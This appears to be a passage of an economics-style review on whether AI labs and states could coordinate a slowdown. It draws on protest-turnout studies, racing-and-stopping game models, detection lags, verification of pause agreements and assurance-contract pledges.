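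In Ding's numerical example, defenders reduce the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points after a public warning, but a rival that speeds up raises it by 4. The table shows the effect of increasing the reward for reporting.

| Reward for reporting | Labs with evidence that report it | Chance that a public warning speeds up the rival | Change in accident risk per public warning |
|---|---|---|---|
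| None | 4% | 11% | −2.5 points |
| Moderate | 21% | 61% | −0.6 points |
| Large | 38% | 100% | +1.0 points |
| Moderate, with a confidential channel added | 32% | 8% | −2.7 points |

The confidential channel lets a lab inform some defenders without its rival finding out. Advanced labs send part of their evidence through it, and the rival then reacts to far fewer of the public warnings.

This answers the objection for dangers that defenders can deal with, such as software that needs patching. Ding's rival can only keep to its planned pace or speed up, so no warning could slow it down. If the danger calls for a joint slowdown, a confidential report to defenders would not be enough, because the rival labs would still not know that they all shared the same fear.

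## What does research on protests show about joining when others join?

Threshold models and most global games treat joining as a strategic complement, meaning that people are more willing to join when they expect others to. But joining a protest could be a strategic substitute. If a successful protest also benefits people who stay home, someone who expects a huge crowd may leave the marching to others. Economists have tested this by changing people's expectations about whether others will join and recording who turns up. Their results conflict, and some of the likely reasons also apply to a slowdown.

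### Two protests that people left to others

Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, studied the march on 1 July 2016 that Hong Kong's democracy movement held every year on the anniversary of the city's return from British to Chinese rule. A week before the march, 1,234 students at one university guessed what share of the participants in the study planned to march and what share would, with a small payment for accuracy. The day before the march, the researchers told a random two-thirds of the students that 17 percent of participants planned to go.

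Among students who had guessed too low, this news raised expected turnout by about 4.5 percentage points, and their own attendance fell. Among those who had guessed too high, it lowered expected turnout by about 9.5 points, and their own attendance rose.

| | Marched, of those who heard the figure | Marched, of those who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Had guessed below 17% | 8 of 585 (1.4%) | 10 of 288 (3.5%) |
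| Had guessed above 17% | 18 of 248 (7.3%) | 1 of 113 (0.9%) |

Overall, each extra percentage point of expected turnout among fellow students reduced a student's own chance of marching by about 0.55 percentage points. This figure is approximate because the news also affected students' expectations of turnout across the city.

The main weakness is that only 37 of the students marched. The fall in the first row rests on 18 people and is significant only at the 10 percent level, though the rise in the second row is much clearer. Attendance is also self-reported. To check the students' honesty, Cantoni and colleagues asked some of them sensitive questions directly and let others answer in a way that hid their individual views. The two methods gave similar results on independence for Hong Kong and on the Communist Party, but students asked directly understated their support for violence. The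 students probably had little reason to lie about a legal, peaceful march. A wish to please the researchers would probably have had the opposite effect, making students who heard that more people were going more likely to say they went too.

*Free-Riding for Future* (Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert, 2021) used a similar design to study the global climate strike of 20 September 2019, the first to which the organisers explicitly invited adults. The sample was 1,510 adults in Berlin, Hamburg, Munich and Cologne. A random two-thirds of them learned that about a third of the respondents in their city were planning or inclined to go. This raised their expectations of turnout by about 4 percentage points or lowered them by about 5.5, depending on what they had guessed. Each additional point of expected turnout reduced a person's own chance of going by an estimated 0.67 points.

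About 166 of these people took part, so the result doesn't depend on a handful of marchers, but it is more sensitive to the statistical model. In the raw data, people who expected a higher turnout were slightly more likely to go, perhaps because enthusiasts expect others to be enthusiastic too. The negative effect appears only when the analysis uses the changes in expectations that the experiment produced. The model also predicts that 33 percent would have gone if everyone's expectations had fallen by 20 points, but the experiment never changed average expectations by nearly that much. The participants came from a market-research panel and reported their attendance eleven weeks or more after the event.

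Jarke-Neuert and colleagues point out that if people are less likely to protest when they expect others to, this free-riding partly cancels out anything that makes people keener to protest. An organiser who exaggerates the expected crowd could even make it smaller. The Hong Kong students had expected, on average, about 155,000 people across the city, and 26,000 came. Free-riding may not explain the low turnout, however, because a bookseller who was going to lead the march withdrew that morning, fearing for his safety.

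### Classmates, friends and a social network

In 2011, high-school and university students in Chile protested against an expensive and segregated education system. González (*Collective action in networks*, 2020) studied about 500,000 high-school pupils on 16 June, a national day of protest, when 21 percent of them skipped school. He used enrolment records to map each pupil's network of classmates since 2007, about 80 people on average.

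Classmates influence one another and share teachers and neighbourhoods, so similar behaviour doesn't prove that one pupil followed another. González therefore looked at pupils in other schools who had once been in a class with a given pupil's classmates. If many of those pupils in other schools had skipped school during an earlier protest on 12 May, the classmates were more likely to be absent on 16 June, for reasons that probably had little to do with the given pupil.

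Absences in a pupil's network made no clear difference to whether the pupil skipped school until about half the network was absent. Their influence was strongest at 60 to 70 percent, and a pupil whose whole network was absent was about 20 percentage points more likely to skip school. González sees this as consistent with Granovetter's thresholds. The exact level at which absences begin to matter is uncertain, since González's 2018 working paper put it at 40 percent.

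The effect was also fairly weak. On average, a 10-percentage-point rise in absence in a pupil's network raised the pupil's own chance of skipping school by about one point, which was apparently not enough for absence to spread by itself.

Skipping school is also an imperfect measure of protesting. González estimates that about 22 percent of the pupils who skipped school because of the protest were at the main rally in Santiago, based on a count of school uniforms in video of the event. Some of the others protested elsewhere and some stayed at home. Pupils may have skipped when their friends did because a day off is more fun with friends. The study also leaves out schools that were closed on 16 June, some of them because students had occupied the buildings.

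For *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2021) returned to the same Hong Kong university to find out whether attending one march makes students more likely to attend another. They offered some students HK$350 (about US$45) to help estimate the size of the 2017 march, which meant going to it. They also varied how many students in the same subject and year received the offer. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more likely students with the offer were to march than others in their group.

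| Students in the group with the offer | One at most | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, with payment | +13.3 | +10.5 | +10.5 |
| 2018, without payment | −3.3 | +2.9 | +8.4 |

In 2017, the money worked about equally well regardless of how many classmates were offered it. In 2018, students who had been offered it were more likely to march again only if at least half of their group had been offered it too. In those groups they had made more politically active friends, and in the groups with the most offers they were the most likely to follow through on a plan to march. There was no convincing evidence that changes in their political views explained the difference. Only about 38 of the 849 students marched in 2018, so the estimates are imprecise, and the negative estimate may be due to chance.

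The largest effect on turnout comes from Russia, where protests followed fraud in the parliamentary elections of December 2011. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) compares 625 cities with different numbers of users of VK, the country's main social network. VK's first users were mostly students who had studied in Saint Petersburg at the same time as its founder, and it spread early in their home towns. The researchers could therefore compare cities that had sent students to Saint Petersburg when the founder was studying there with cities that had sent them a little earlier or later.

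A 10 percent increase in the number of VK users raised the probability of a protest by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19 percent. These figures are from the paper as published in 2020, which has since had an *Online Corrigendum*. The effect appeared only above a certain level of VK use. Enikolopov and colleagues conclude that VK mainly made it easier to organise. It doesn't seem to have worked by turning people against the government, since the governing party did better in cities with more users. In larger cities, there were fewer protests where users were split between VK and Facebook, although people discussed the fraud on both.

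Mobile phones may have had a similar effect in Africa. Manacorda and Tesei, whose work Jarke-Neuert and colleagues discuss, found that between 1998 and 2012 phone coverage led to more protest, but only during economic downturns. The pattern fits a model in which people are keener to protest when their neighbours do.

### Why the findings differ

The two experiments that found free-riding changed mainly how many people the participants expected to come, whereas the studies from Chile, Russia and Africa measured several influences at once. People can learn from a friend or a social network where to meet and what the government has done, as well as who else is going. Cantoni and colleagues make this criticism of earlier versions of all three studies. The evidence that people free-ride on expected turnout is therefore more direct than the evidence that they match it. But in a real campaign these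 influences usually arrive together, and their combined effect can still be to spread participation.

People can also learn about the cause itself from turnout, since a larger crowd than expected suggests that discontent is widespread. Lohmann treats turnout this way in a 1994 study of the Monday demonstrations in Leipzig, which helped bring down the East German government. Cantoni and colleagues point out that studies done after a movement has succeeded, including Lohmann's, cannot reliably measure what people expected beforehand. In their own experiment, any encouragement students drew from the 17 percent figure was weaker than the temptation to stay at home.

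It also matters who the others are. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that the size of the whole crowd affects whether a protest succeeds or provokes the police, while having friends there makes attending easier and more enjoyable. A student might therefore be more inclined to go because three friends are going, but less inclined because 100,000 strangers are. The Chilean results fit this explanation. Classmates had more influence in small networks and just as much influence in places without mobile internet, which González takes as a sign that conformity mattered more than information. González also cites Hager and colleagues, who found that beliefs about turnout affected participation in rallies in Germany.

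Another possible reason is how large the crowd is compared with the number of people needed for the protest to succeed. Suppose a protest works if at least four of six people take part, and one of them thinks each of the other five is equally likely to join. If everyone shares the benefit of success, this person's joining makes a difference only when exactly three others join. If only participants benefit, joining gets this person the benefit whenever at least three others join.

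| Chance that each of the others joins | 30% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that joining pays if everyone shares the benefit | 13% | 35% | 7% |
| Chance that joining pays if only participants benefit | 16% | 68% | 99% |

Some benefits of a protest go to everyone, such as the repeal of an unpopular law. In that case, more people joining gives a person more reason to join while success is in doubt, but less reason once the others can probably succeed alone. When a benefit goes only to participants, such as the pleasure of marching with friends, more people joining always gives a person more reason to join.

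Hong Kong's marches had produced shared benefits of this kind. About 500,000 people marched in 2003, and the government withdrew a national security bill. In 2012, after a march of up to 400,000, it withdrew a plan for compulsory patriotic education. A student who expected another huge crowd might have felt unnecessary. But Cantoni and colleagues did not ask students whether they thought their own presence could be decisive. In a crowd of that size, the chance that one person is decisive is close to zero. They also warn that the effect might have been reversed at a different level of turnout.

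The aim of the protest may matter for a similar reason. In a theoretical model by Shadmehr, which Jarke-Neuert and colleagues cite, the incentive to free-ride outweighs the need to coordinate when a movement has modest goals, and the reverse is true when it wants to overthrow the whole system. The Hong Kong marches were part of a long campaign, and each march could win something short of democracy. People have more reason to wait for others to join when an uprising will either topple a dictator or end in defeat.

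The threat of repression can make people more or less willing to join a protest as it grows. The Hong Kong students thought that a larger march was more likely to succeed but also more likely to provoke a violent crackdown. That fear makes sense under a government that tolerates small protests but not large ones. Where the police will attack any protest, a bigger crowd makes each person safer, so people have more reason to join when others do.

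Some people also protest to show what kind of person they are. In a survey of 59 people who joined the 2017 march in Hong Kong, 28 said they had expected it to bring political change, and 27 said being politically active was an important part of their identity. Going to a small march is a stronger sign of commitment than going to a large one. In the 2016 experiment, some students marched after learning that fewer people would attend than they had thought. Their friends were more strongly anti-authoritarian than other marchers' friends. These students may have wanted to impress their friends, but the evidence is only suggestive.

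### From protesters to labs and states

The closest equivalent of a protester in the AI industry is probably an employee deciding whether to sign a public statement. Signing is easier when friends have already signed, and a long list of names gives each person some protection. But someone who sees a thousand names may think that one more would add nothing. Labs and states differ from protesters in more important ways than employees do, and the protest studies can't show the net effect of these differences.

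**There are few states and labs, which makes matching more likely as long as the slowdown still needs more parties.** If four of six labs have to slow down and a lab can see that exactly three have done so, it knows that its choice will decide the outcome. A marcher can almost never know this. The economist Mancur Olson, whom González quotes, argued in 1965 that "small groups will further their common interests better than large groups". If a slowdown cannot work without both the United States and China, the case for matching is stronger still for them, because neither can leave the task to somebody else.

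Even in a small group, members can free-ride once enough others take part. Suppose six labs are in the position of the six people in the table and everyone shares the benefit. If a lab loses a fifth of what success is worth to it by slowing, it joins when it thinks each rival has a 60 percent chance of slowing. It stays out at 30 percent because success is too unlikely, and at 90 percent because the others will probably succeed without it.

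The aim of the slowdown affects how soon this happens. A ban that one holdout could ruin resembles overthrowing a regime, since nobody gains much unless nearly everyone joins. Pacing might resemble a protest with modest goals. If four labs could provide most of the extra time that safety researchers need, the last two would have less reason to slow down, even if joining would still help.

**Labs and states make choices that last for months.** A march is over in an afternoon, which leaves no time to join and then drop out months later because too few others came. Labs and states can watch one another and change course during a slowdown, which makes them more likely to match each other's choices. Economists have found that some people contribute to a shared benefit only if others do. Cantoni and colleagues note that this behaviour, called conditional cooperation, can turn an apparent free-riding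 problem into one in which people have more reason to join when others do. A long slowdown might also create working relationships between labs, somewhat as the 2017 march created friendships between students. But this comparison is weak because labs, unlike the students, compete for customers.

A lab that has to stay slow for months also loses more if no other lab follows, so labs that match each other could keep racing as easily as they could stay slow.

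**Labs can hide what they do.** Pupils in Chile could tell from the empty desks which classmates were absent, but a lab can announce a slowdown and secretly go on training a stronger model. This makes free-riding more likely, both because the lab may escape punishment and because honest rivals can't be sure whom to match. If a lab instead slows down quietly, perhaps to avoid alarming investors, its rivals won't know there is a slowdown to match.

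**Labs' governments may object.** If a government would accept one cautious lab but step in to stop an industry-wide slowdown, each lab that joins raises the risk for the others, much as a growing march did in Hong Kong. That gives labs a reason to stay out. If the government would punish any lab that slowed, a larger group might be harder to punish, so labs would have more reason to move together.

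**The effect of joining on reputation depends on how many others have already joined.** The first lab to slow would stand out as unusually responsible, while the fifth would attract much less attention. But the last lab still racing might look reckless. Cantoni and colleagues describe a model by Bénabou and Tirole in which each person who does a costly good deed weakens others' incentive to do it when few people do, but strengthens it when most do. By this logic, concern for reputation would encourage free-riding early in a slowdown and matching later. Reputation probably matters more to a company that needs to recruit researchers than to a government that sees AI as a question of national security.

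**Staying out of a slowdown brings a competitive gain.** A lab that keeps racing can take customers from every rival that slows, and a state may gain military power. A person who stays home from a protest can share in its success but usually gains nothing extra from each person who marches. The competitive gain makes free-riding much more likely, and none of the protest studies measures anything like it.

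The six-lab example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that, for each rival that slows, a lab still racing gains a tenth of what a successful slowdown would be worth to it. The table shows the expected advantage of slowing over racing as a share of that value, before counting any other losses.

| Chance that each rival slows | 30% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone shares the benefit | −2% | +5% | −38% |
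| Only participants benefit | +1% | +38% | +54% |

When everyone shares the benefit, the competitive gain nearly cancels the reason to slow even at 60 percent, where a lab's own choice is most likely to be decisive. At 90 percent, expecting almost everyone else to slow becomes a strong reason to race. Convincing each lab that its rivals are about to slow could then backfire, as news of a higher turnout did in Hong Kong. Reserving government contracts or extra chips for labs that slow would reduce this risk.

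## What does it cost to stop first?

A lab that stops before its rivals loses ground until they follow, and loses it for good if they never do. How much it loses depends on how soon the rivals notice, whether they would then stop too, and whether the lab can restart if they don't.

### When stopping is final

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that improve their technology at the same steady speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm that stops keeps the business it has built, but its rival can continue to take customers from it. Until both firms have stopped, a catastrophe may end both firms' profits, and the risk of this depends only on the more advanced technology.

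Advancing further raises a firm's profits at some proportional rate, but exposes all of those profits to catastrophe at the hazard rate λ. If its rival has stopped, the firm does best to stop too once the proportional rate of gain is no greater than λ.

This rule gives two limits on how far the technology goes. The ceiling is the point at which a firm would stop if its rival were level with it and would never advance further. The floor is the point at which it would stop if its rival had never started, which in effect makes it a monopolist. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the frontier always ends up between the floor and the ceiling.

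At the ceiling, a firm left alone in the race would want to stop. Either firm can therefore stop there knowing that the other will follow immediately, so it loses nothing by going first. The same is true for any number of firms, because each one that stops can count on the rest to follow.

In one of their examples, a firm's potential market grows at rate β as its technology improves, and its share of that market depends on its lead. The parameter γ measures how much a lead matters. The hazard starts at λ₀ and grows at rate κ as the frontier advances. Two level firms each have a proportional gain of β + γ/2, so:

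ceiling = (1/κ) ln[(β + γ/2)/λ₀]

The floor is the value of t at which β + γ/(e^(γt) + 1) = λ₀e^(κt). The table uses β = 0.3, κ = 0.4 and λ₀ = 0.2. It measures technology by how long a firm has been advancing and calculates the chances of catastrophe from the same formulas.

| How much a lead matters (γ) | Floor | Ceiling | Chance of catastrophe before the floor | Chance of catastrophe before the ceiling |
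|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 22% | 22% |
| 1 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 44% | 78% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 4.7 | 36% | 94% |

Perfect information about rivals therefore doesn't make the race safe. When γ is 1, in one equilibrium both firms stop at the ceiling, by which time a catastrophe has probably happened. If they could bind themselves to stop together, they would choose about 1.0, because an advance that both make wins neither any market share. Neither firm can bring this about alone, because a rival that saw it stop at 1.0 would continue to at least 1.9.

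### When rivals notice late

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. During this detection lag, the firm that stopped loses business to a rival that is still improving, and the risk of catastrophe continues. If the lag is long enough, neither firm gains by stopping first. Never stopping is then an equilibrium, and it makes catastrophe certain.

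A second example shows how long is too long. A firm's profits now grow at rate α with its own technology and shrink at rate β with its rival's. The hazard λ is constant and greater than α, so both firms would stop at once if each could see the other. With a discount rate of r, endless racing can sustain itself when the average lag is longer than:

(λ − α + β)/(rα)

With r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the limit on the average lag is 15 units of time. This is surprisingly long, given that a catastrophe arrives after one unit on average if the race continues. If a firm stops first at that limit, there is only about a 6 percent chance that its rival notices before a catastrophe. Stopping is still worthwhile because a joint stop is worth 10 times current profits, while endless racing is worth only 1.2 times. If the hazard doubles, the limit rises to 35.

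When detection is faster than this, every equilibrium in the example ends with both firms stopping. Each would still rather stop second, so they may hold out against each other for a while in a war of attrition. The advantage of stopping second is about 7.5 times the average lag when the lag is short, and each unit of further racing lowers each firm's payoff by about 7.5. A firm that holds out for much longer than one lag therefore loses more than it can gain by stopping second. Under somewhat broader conditions, Fudenberg and Koh show that fast detection keeps the expected overshoot past the ceiling to the same order as the lag.

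### When a rival might never stop

A firm may also fear that its rival will race whatever happens. Suppose each firm thinks the other is willing to stop with probability p. If both are willing, one could stop first and hope the other follows, or both could stop on an agreed date. An agreed date creates a new temptation to keep racing until there is proof that the other firm has stopped.

In the same example, with an average lag of 2, there are three zones of trust:

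- **p below 9 percent:** neither firm ever stops, in any equilibrium.
- **p from 9 to 17 percent:** stopping together on an agreed date is an equilibrium, but so is racing forever.
- **p above 17 percent:** stopping first can pay, so endless racing by both firms becomes unlikely. If p is 50 percent, two willing firms race forever at most 4 percent of the time.

These percentages are low because a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as the race. If that ratio were smaller, firms would need more trust to stop.

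Faster detection makes stopping first more attractive, because a willing rival follows sooner. But it also makes it cheaper to wait for proof, which undermines an agreed date. Suppose p is about 8 percent:

| Average detection lag | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Longer than 2.3 | Both stop on an agreed date, or neither stops |
| Between 0.6 and 2.3 | Neither stops |
| Shorter than 0.6 | Stopping first can pay |

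Cutting the lag from 3 to 1 would therefore rule out the only workable agreement, and stopping would become possible again only once the lag fell to about half a unit. In this example, the problem disappears once p is above about 12 percent. So a partly built monitoring system is most likely to do harm between rivals that barely trust each other, as may be the case with the United States and China.

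Waiting looks more helpful in global games. In *Coordination and delay in global games* (Dasgupta, 2007), players can put off an irreversible decision to join. Those who wait get better information but gain less from joining. When the errors in their information are very small, the option to wait makes coordination failures rarer, if players gain more by joining early than late. *Strategic Delay in Global Games* (Larson, 2016) also finds that if players lose little by waiting, delay can lead them to invest together whenever the investment is worth waiting for.

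A slowdown probably fails Dasgupta's condition, because a lab that stops second keeps a lead over the one that stopped first. Governments could change that by reserving a benefit, such as better terms on public contracts, for the first labs to stop.

### When a lab can start again

Labs can usually resume after a pause, so they lose much less by stopping first. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a later model by the same two economists, lets firms change speed at any time. In the model, there is no risk while the frontier stays at or below a safe level, which rises at a fraction g of full speed. A firm's profits again grow at rate α with its own capability and fall at rate β with its rival's.

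The outcome depends on the hazard above the safe level. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), firms that start tied at the safe level cannot sustain a safe pace. If it is between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria. At higher values, pacing is still an equilibrium but constant racing is not, because a leader would gain by slowing briefly even if its rival never did. If g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

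In one example the hazard is equivalent to a constant 0.9, so both equilibria exist. A firm with a small lead slows to the safe pace and lets its rival catch up. If the rival keeps racing, the first firm resumes racing and earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits, 1.5 percent less than the 0.3448 it would have earned by racing throughout. If the rival joins it at the safe pace, the firm earns about 0.370 by the same formulas, so the attempt is worthwhile if the rival is at least 17 percent likely to join. The required probability was two-thirds in the first slow-or-race game, where a party could not change its mind.

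This assumes that each firm can see what the other is doing. If a firm can hide new capabilities until it deploys them, it can cheat and build up a lead before its rival responds. The table applies the paper's formula to a constant hazard, using a discount rate of 3. It shows how long capabilities can stay hidden before pacing breaks down, as a share of the average time to a catastrophe at that hazard.

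| Hazard above the safe level | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest hidden period | Pacing impossible | 5% | 28% | 55% | No limit |

Fudenberg and Koh see this as a reason for labs to let outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, track their internal models. This access would matter most at intermediate levels of danger. Above the upper cutoff, a firm would keep to the safe pace even if it could cheat without being detected.

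### How long a leader can wait

A country with a lead can stop first for a while without being overtaken. In Gan's scenario in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. If the leader spends those 12 months on safety research, the chance of a global catastrophe falls from 80 to 29 percent. A joint pause of the same length would lower it only slightly more, to 27 percent.

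That result assumes that the first country to build AI that outperforms human scientists in every field also ends the danger from the other country's AI, for example by defending against it. If the follower's AI stays dangerous until it reaches the same level, the leader's pause only lowers the chance of catastrophe from 99 to 94 percent, so a leader should not count on a lone pause to protect it.

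A joint pause can last longer, but the growing stock of chips speeds up any secret programme. A programme that would take 12 months to reach the frozen frontier if it began at the start of the pause would take 8.6 months if it began a year in, and 5.7 months if it began two years in. The other country would therefore have less time to respond.

Gan calculates how likely a breakout must be to be caught in time for an agreement to pause to hold. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it breaks out and the other doesn't respond in time, 1 if both race, and 0.6 if it stays paused while the other races. If a country is caught in time, the other restarts and both get 1. The expected payoff from breaking out is therefore 3.2 − 2.2q, where q is the probability of being caught in time. Once q reaches about 32 percent, breaking out is no better than complying.

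That is far from certain detection, but monitoring has to intensify as the response time shrinks, and both countries have to pay for it. With Gan's assumed costs, they are willing to pay until month 18.9 of the pause.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
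| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Cannot start |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |

The fifth row shows a problem for labs of similar strength. The follower is still six months behind but could catch up in 4.4 months, which leaves too little time to respond on terms both would accept.

The threat to restart also has to be credible. The example assumes a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race, and at that risk the threat is credible because racing is worth 1 and staying paused only 0.6. When Gan uses the scenario's own figure of 80 percent, both countries have more reason to want a pause, but the leader would rather let the follower cheat than rejoin the race, so no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. Safety research makes the threat credible after about six months, and the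 agreement can then hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

### How people behave when a rival pulls ahead

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* had 338 people, recruited online, play a simple race in pairs as rival companies. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them a step and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the winner received 100 points.

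Unsafe choices also brought a larger immediate payoff, but they raised the chance that a player who won or tied would lose everything. This risk rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen the unsafe option, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The table shows the average payoff a player could expect under the rules.

| Maximum risk | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
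| Both players always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always safe against a player who is always unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At a maximum risk of 90 percent, two unsafe players did much worse than two safe ones. People often chose the unsafe option anyway, with no significant difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups. A separate test of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices. It was hard for both players to stay safe because a single unsafe round could win the whole prize at little risk.

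The patterns that did appear came from analyses the researchers had not planned in advance. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development rose by a factor of about 1.8 or 1.9 if the rival had just done so. The evidence on falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. After two safe moves, players who were ahead were less likely to turn unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. After an unsafe move of their own, players who were ahead were more likely to choose unsafe development.

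The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people match a rival's recklessness than that they have a special fear of falling behind. It also left out a large part of the AI problem, because one player's unsafe choices could never cause a disaster for the other.

### Stopping first as a signal

The American pause that Lifland proposes could reassure China only if it were a costly signal, meaning an act that a party with worse intentions would not think worth copying.

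Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study the related question of how the United States could convince other states that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. They point out two difficulties. First, the gains from such a lead could be so large that an aggressive government would do almost anything to look peaceful and then break its word. Second, intentions change, both because new people take office and because power may change the people who hold it.

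They think reassurance would be very hard if rivals were certain that the United States was about to dominate them. Rivals unsure whether the United States could dominate them, or wanted to, might need only a little more reassurance to refrain from a preventive attack.

A pause avoids part of the first difficulty, because the pausing country gives up some of the lead that would make dominance possible. A government that wants to dominate others should be less willing to give that up than one that only wants to be safe. The second difficulty remains, since the next government could end the pause.

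Making a pause easier to bear can also make it less convincing. In *Racing to Ruin* a stop is permanent, so a firm that intends to race forever cannot fake one. The failed slowdown in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cost only 1.5 percent, a loss that a firm with bad intentions could easily accept. A country with a long lead has the same problem, because its rivals may dismiss a short pause as no threat to that lead. Amodei thinks the United States can slow down only as far as its lead over China allows, but a pause would be most convincing as it approached that limit.

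### If one party can win for good

Some opponents of a pause think that no signal could make one last, because the race may have a final winner. Cooperation in repeated games usually depends on the threat of later punishment, and nobody could carry out that threat if some level of AI let its first owner stay ahead permanently. These critics add that a secret programme could look like ordinary research until its owner had won. They argue that a party that cannot tell what its rival is doing should avoid the outcome it would regret most, which is pausing while the rival wins a permanent lead.

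The argument about regret works only if losing is the worst possible outcome. A party that raced and caused a catastrophe, when its rival would have paused, might regret that even more than pausing and losing. Which regret is greater depends on how much worse a catastrophe is than losing. The same comparison determines whether a party races or pauses in the model by Roussel and colleagues.

The argument about repeated games is a fair criticism of both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, in which nobody ever wins permanently. It is a weaker criticism of Gan's agreement, which lasts for a single round and relies on catching a cheater before the breakout succeeds. Raising the value of a successful breakout above 3.2 would add a final prize to Gan's example.

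| Value of a successful breakout | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being caught in time that deters it | 32% | 83% | 98% |
| Average time in which inspectors must find a breakout, if there are 12 months to respond | 31 months | 7 months | 3 months |

If inspectors found a breakout within about three months on average, they could deter countries from attempting one, even for a prize 40 times as valuable as the joint pause. The countries would pay for such monitoring only if it cost about a sixth of what Gan assumes. This monitoring would be too slow if a secret programme could win within a few weeks of starting.

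Much therefore depends on how well countries could check on each other. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. Most of the more technical methods they discuss would need years of research first. Because few companies make the chips, Scher and Thiergart would track them through the supply chain rather than rely on finding secret data centres. However, counting chips would not reveal better algorithms, a problem they list among the main difficulties.

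## Can pledges that bind only with enough signatures remove the risk of joining?

A lab that stops first has to act before it knows whether its rivals will follow. A lab can instead sign a conditional pledge, which binds only once a stated number of others have signed too. Economists call this an assurance contract, and crowdfunding sites use one when they charge backers only if a project reaches its target.

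### What the contract solves

The economist Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, uses the example of a town that needs a dike to stop a flood, where a dike that is too low is useless. The table shows what one resident gains or loses.

| | Others don't help: resident helps / stays home | Others help: resident helps / stays home |
|---|---|---|
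| No contract | −100 / 0 | 900 / 950 |
| Work starts only if enough people volunteer | 0 / 0 | 900 / 950 |
| Work starts only if everyone volunteers | 0 / 0 | 900 / 0 |

If pledges to help build a dike bind only once enough residents sign, no one risks wasted work, but a resident who expects the others to build it still does better by staying home. Requiring every resident to sign removes that temptation too, but then a single refusal means the dike isn't built and the town floods. If signing takes even a little trouble, residents who expect a refusal won't bother.

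The same contract would greatly lower the threshold in the first slow-or-race game, where a party needed to think its rival at least two-thirds likely to slow. Suppose two labs can sign a pledge that binds only if both sign. Each lab gets 4 if both sign and 2 if either refuses, because both then race. Signing is therefore worthwhile if there is any chance that the rival will sign. This is true even in the prisoner's dilemma, provided somebody enforces the pledge.

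If nobody enforces the pledge, each lab must still decide whether to keep it after both have signed. In the first game, the rival's signature may give a lab enough confidence to do so. In the prisoner's dilemma, the signature gives no such confidence, because a lab that planned to race would also sign. With the payoffs used earlier, a penalty of more than 2 for breaking the pledge would make both labs keep it.

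### Choosing the number

With more than two labs, the number of signatures required matters a great deal. In the earlier example of six labs, four must slow for a slowdown to work. Everyone shares the benefit, and a lab that slows gives up a fifth of what success is worth to it. The table shows the expected advantage of joining, as a share of that value, if signers keep their word.

| Chance that each other lab joins | 30% | 60% | 90% |
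|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | −7% | +15% | −13% |
| Pledge binds once four sign | +10% | +21% | −13% |
| Pledge binds once all six sign | +0.2% | +6% | +47% |

The pledge that binds at four signatures helps most when a lab doubts that the others will join. It does almost nothing when each of the others is 90 percent likely to join, because the lab can then expect them to fill the quota without it. The pledge that needs all six signatures prevents free-riding, but if each lab is 90 percent likely to sign, all six will sign only 53 percent of the time.

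A quota can also be too low. If the pledge took effect with three signatures, it could commit three labs to a slowdown that needed four to work. Nobody knows the right number for AI, and it may change as smaller labs catch up. States make a similar choice when they decide how many of them must ratify a treaty before it takes effect.

### Paying people to sign

Tabarrok's solution to the fear that others will refuse is to pay people for signing a pledge that fails. In a dominant assurance contract, an organiser offers each of N people the same terms:

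- **If fewer than K people sign:** each signer receives a payment F.
- **If at least K people sign:** each signer pays S, and the organiser provides something worth V to everybody.

Suppose K equals N, so everyone has to sign. By signing, a person gains F if somebody else refuses and V − S if all the others sign, since refusing would then make the project fail. If F is above zero and S is below V, signing is the better choice whatever the others do. Everyone therefore signs, and the organiser never pays F. For the six labs, a bonus worth a hundredth of a successful slowdown would in theory be enough to get them all to sign.

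The bonus is much less useful against free-riding, because it pays out only when the quota isn't met. In the example with a quota of four and a 90 percent chance that each of the other labs signs, the bonus would have to be nearly 15 times what the slowdown is worth for a lab to prefer signing.

The result is also weaker when people don't know how much the others value the project. Tabarrok works out a case in which valuations are spread evenly between zero and a maximum. With a large group, a profit-seeking organiser sets the quota at about half the group and reaches it only half the time, and the bonus has to be about as large as the contribution. Anyone offering such a contract to AI labs would have to risk paying each signer roughly what it would have lost by slowing, which could be billions of dollars.

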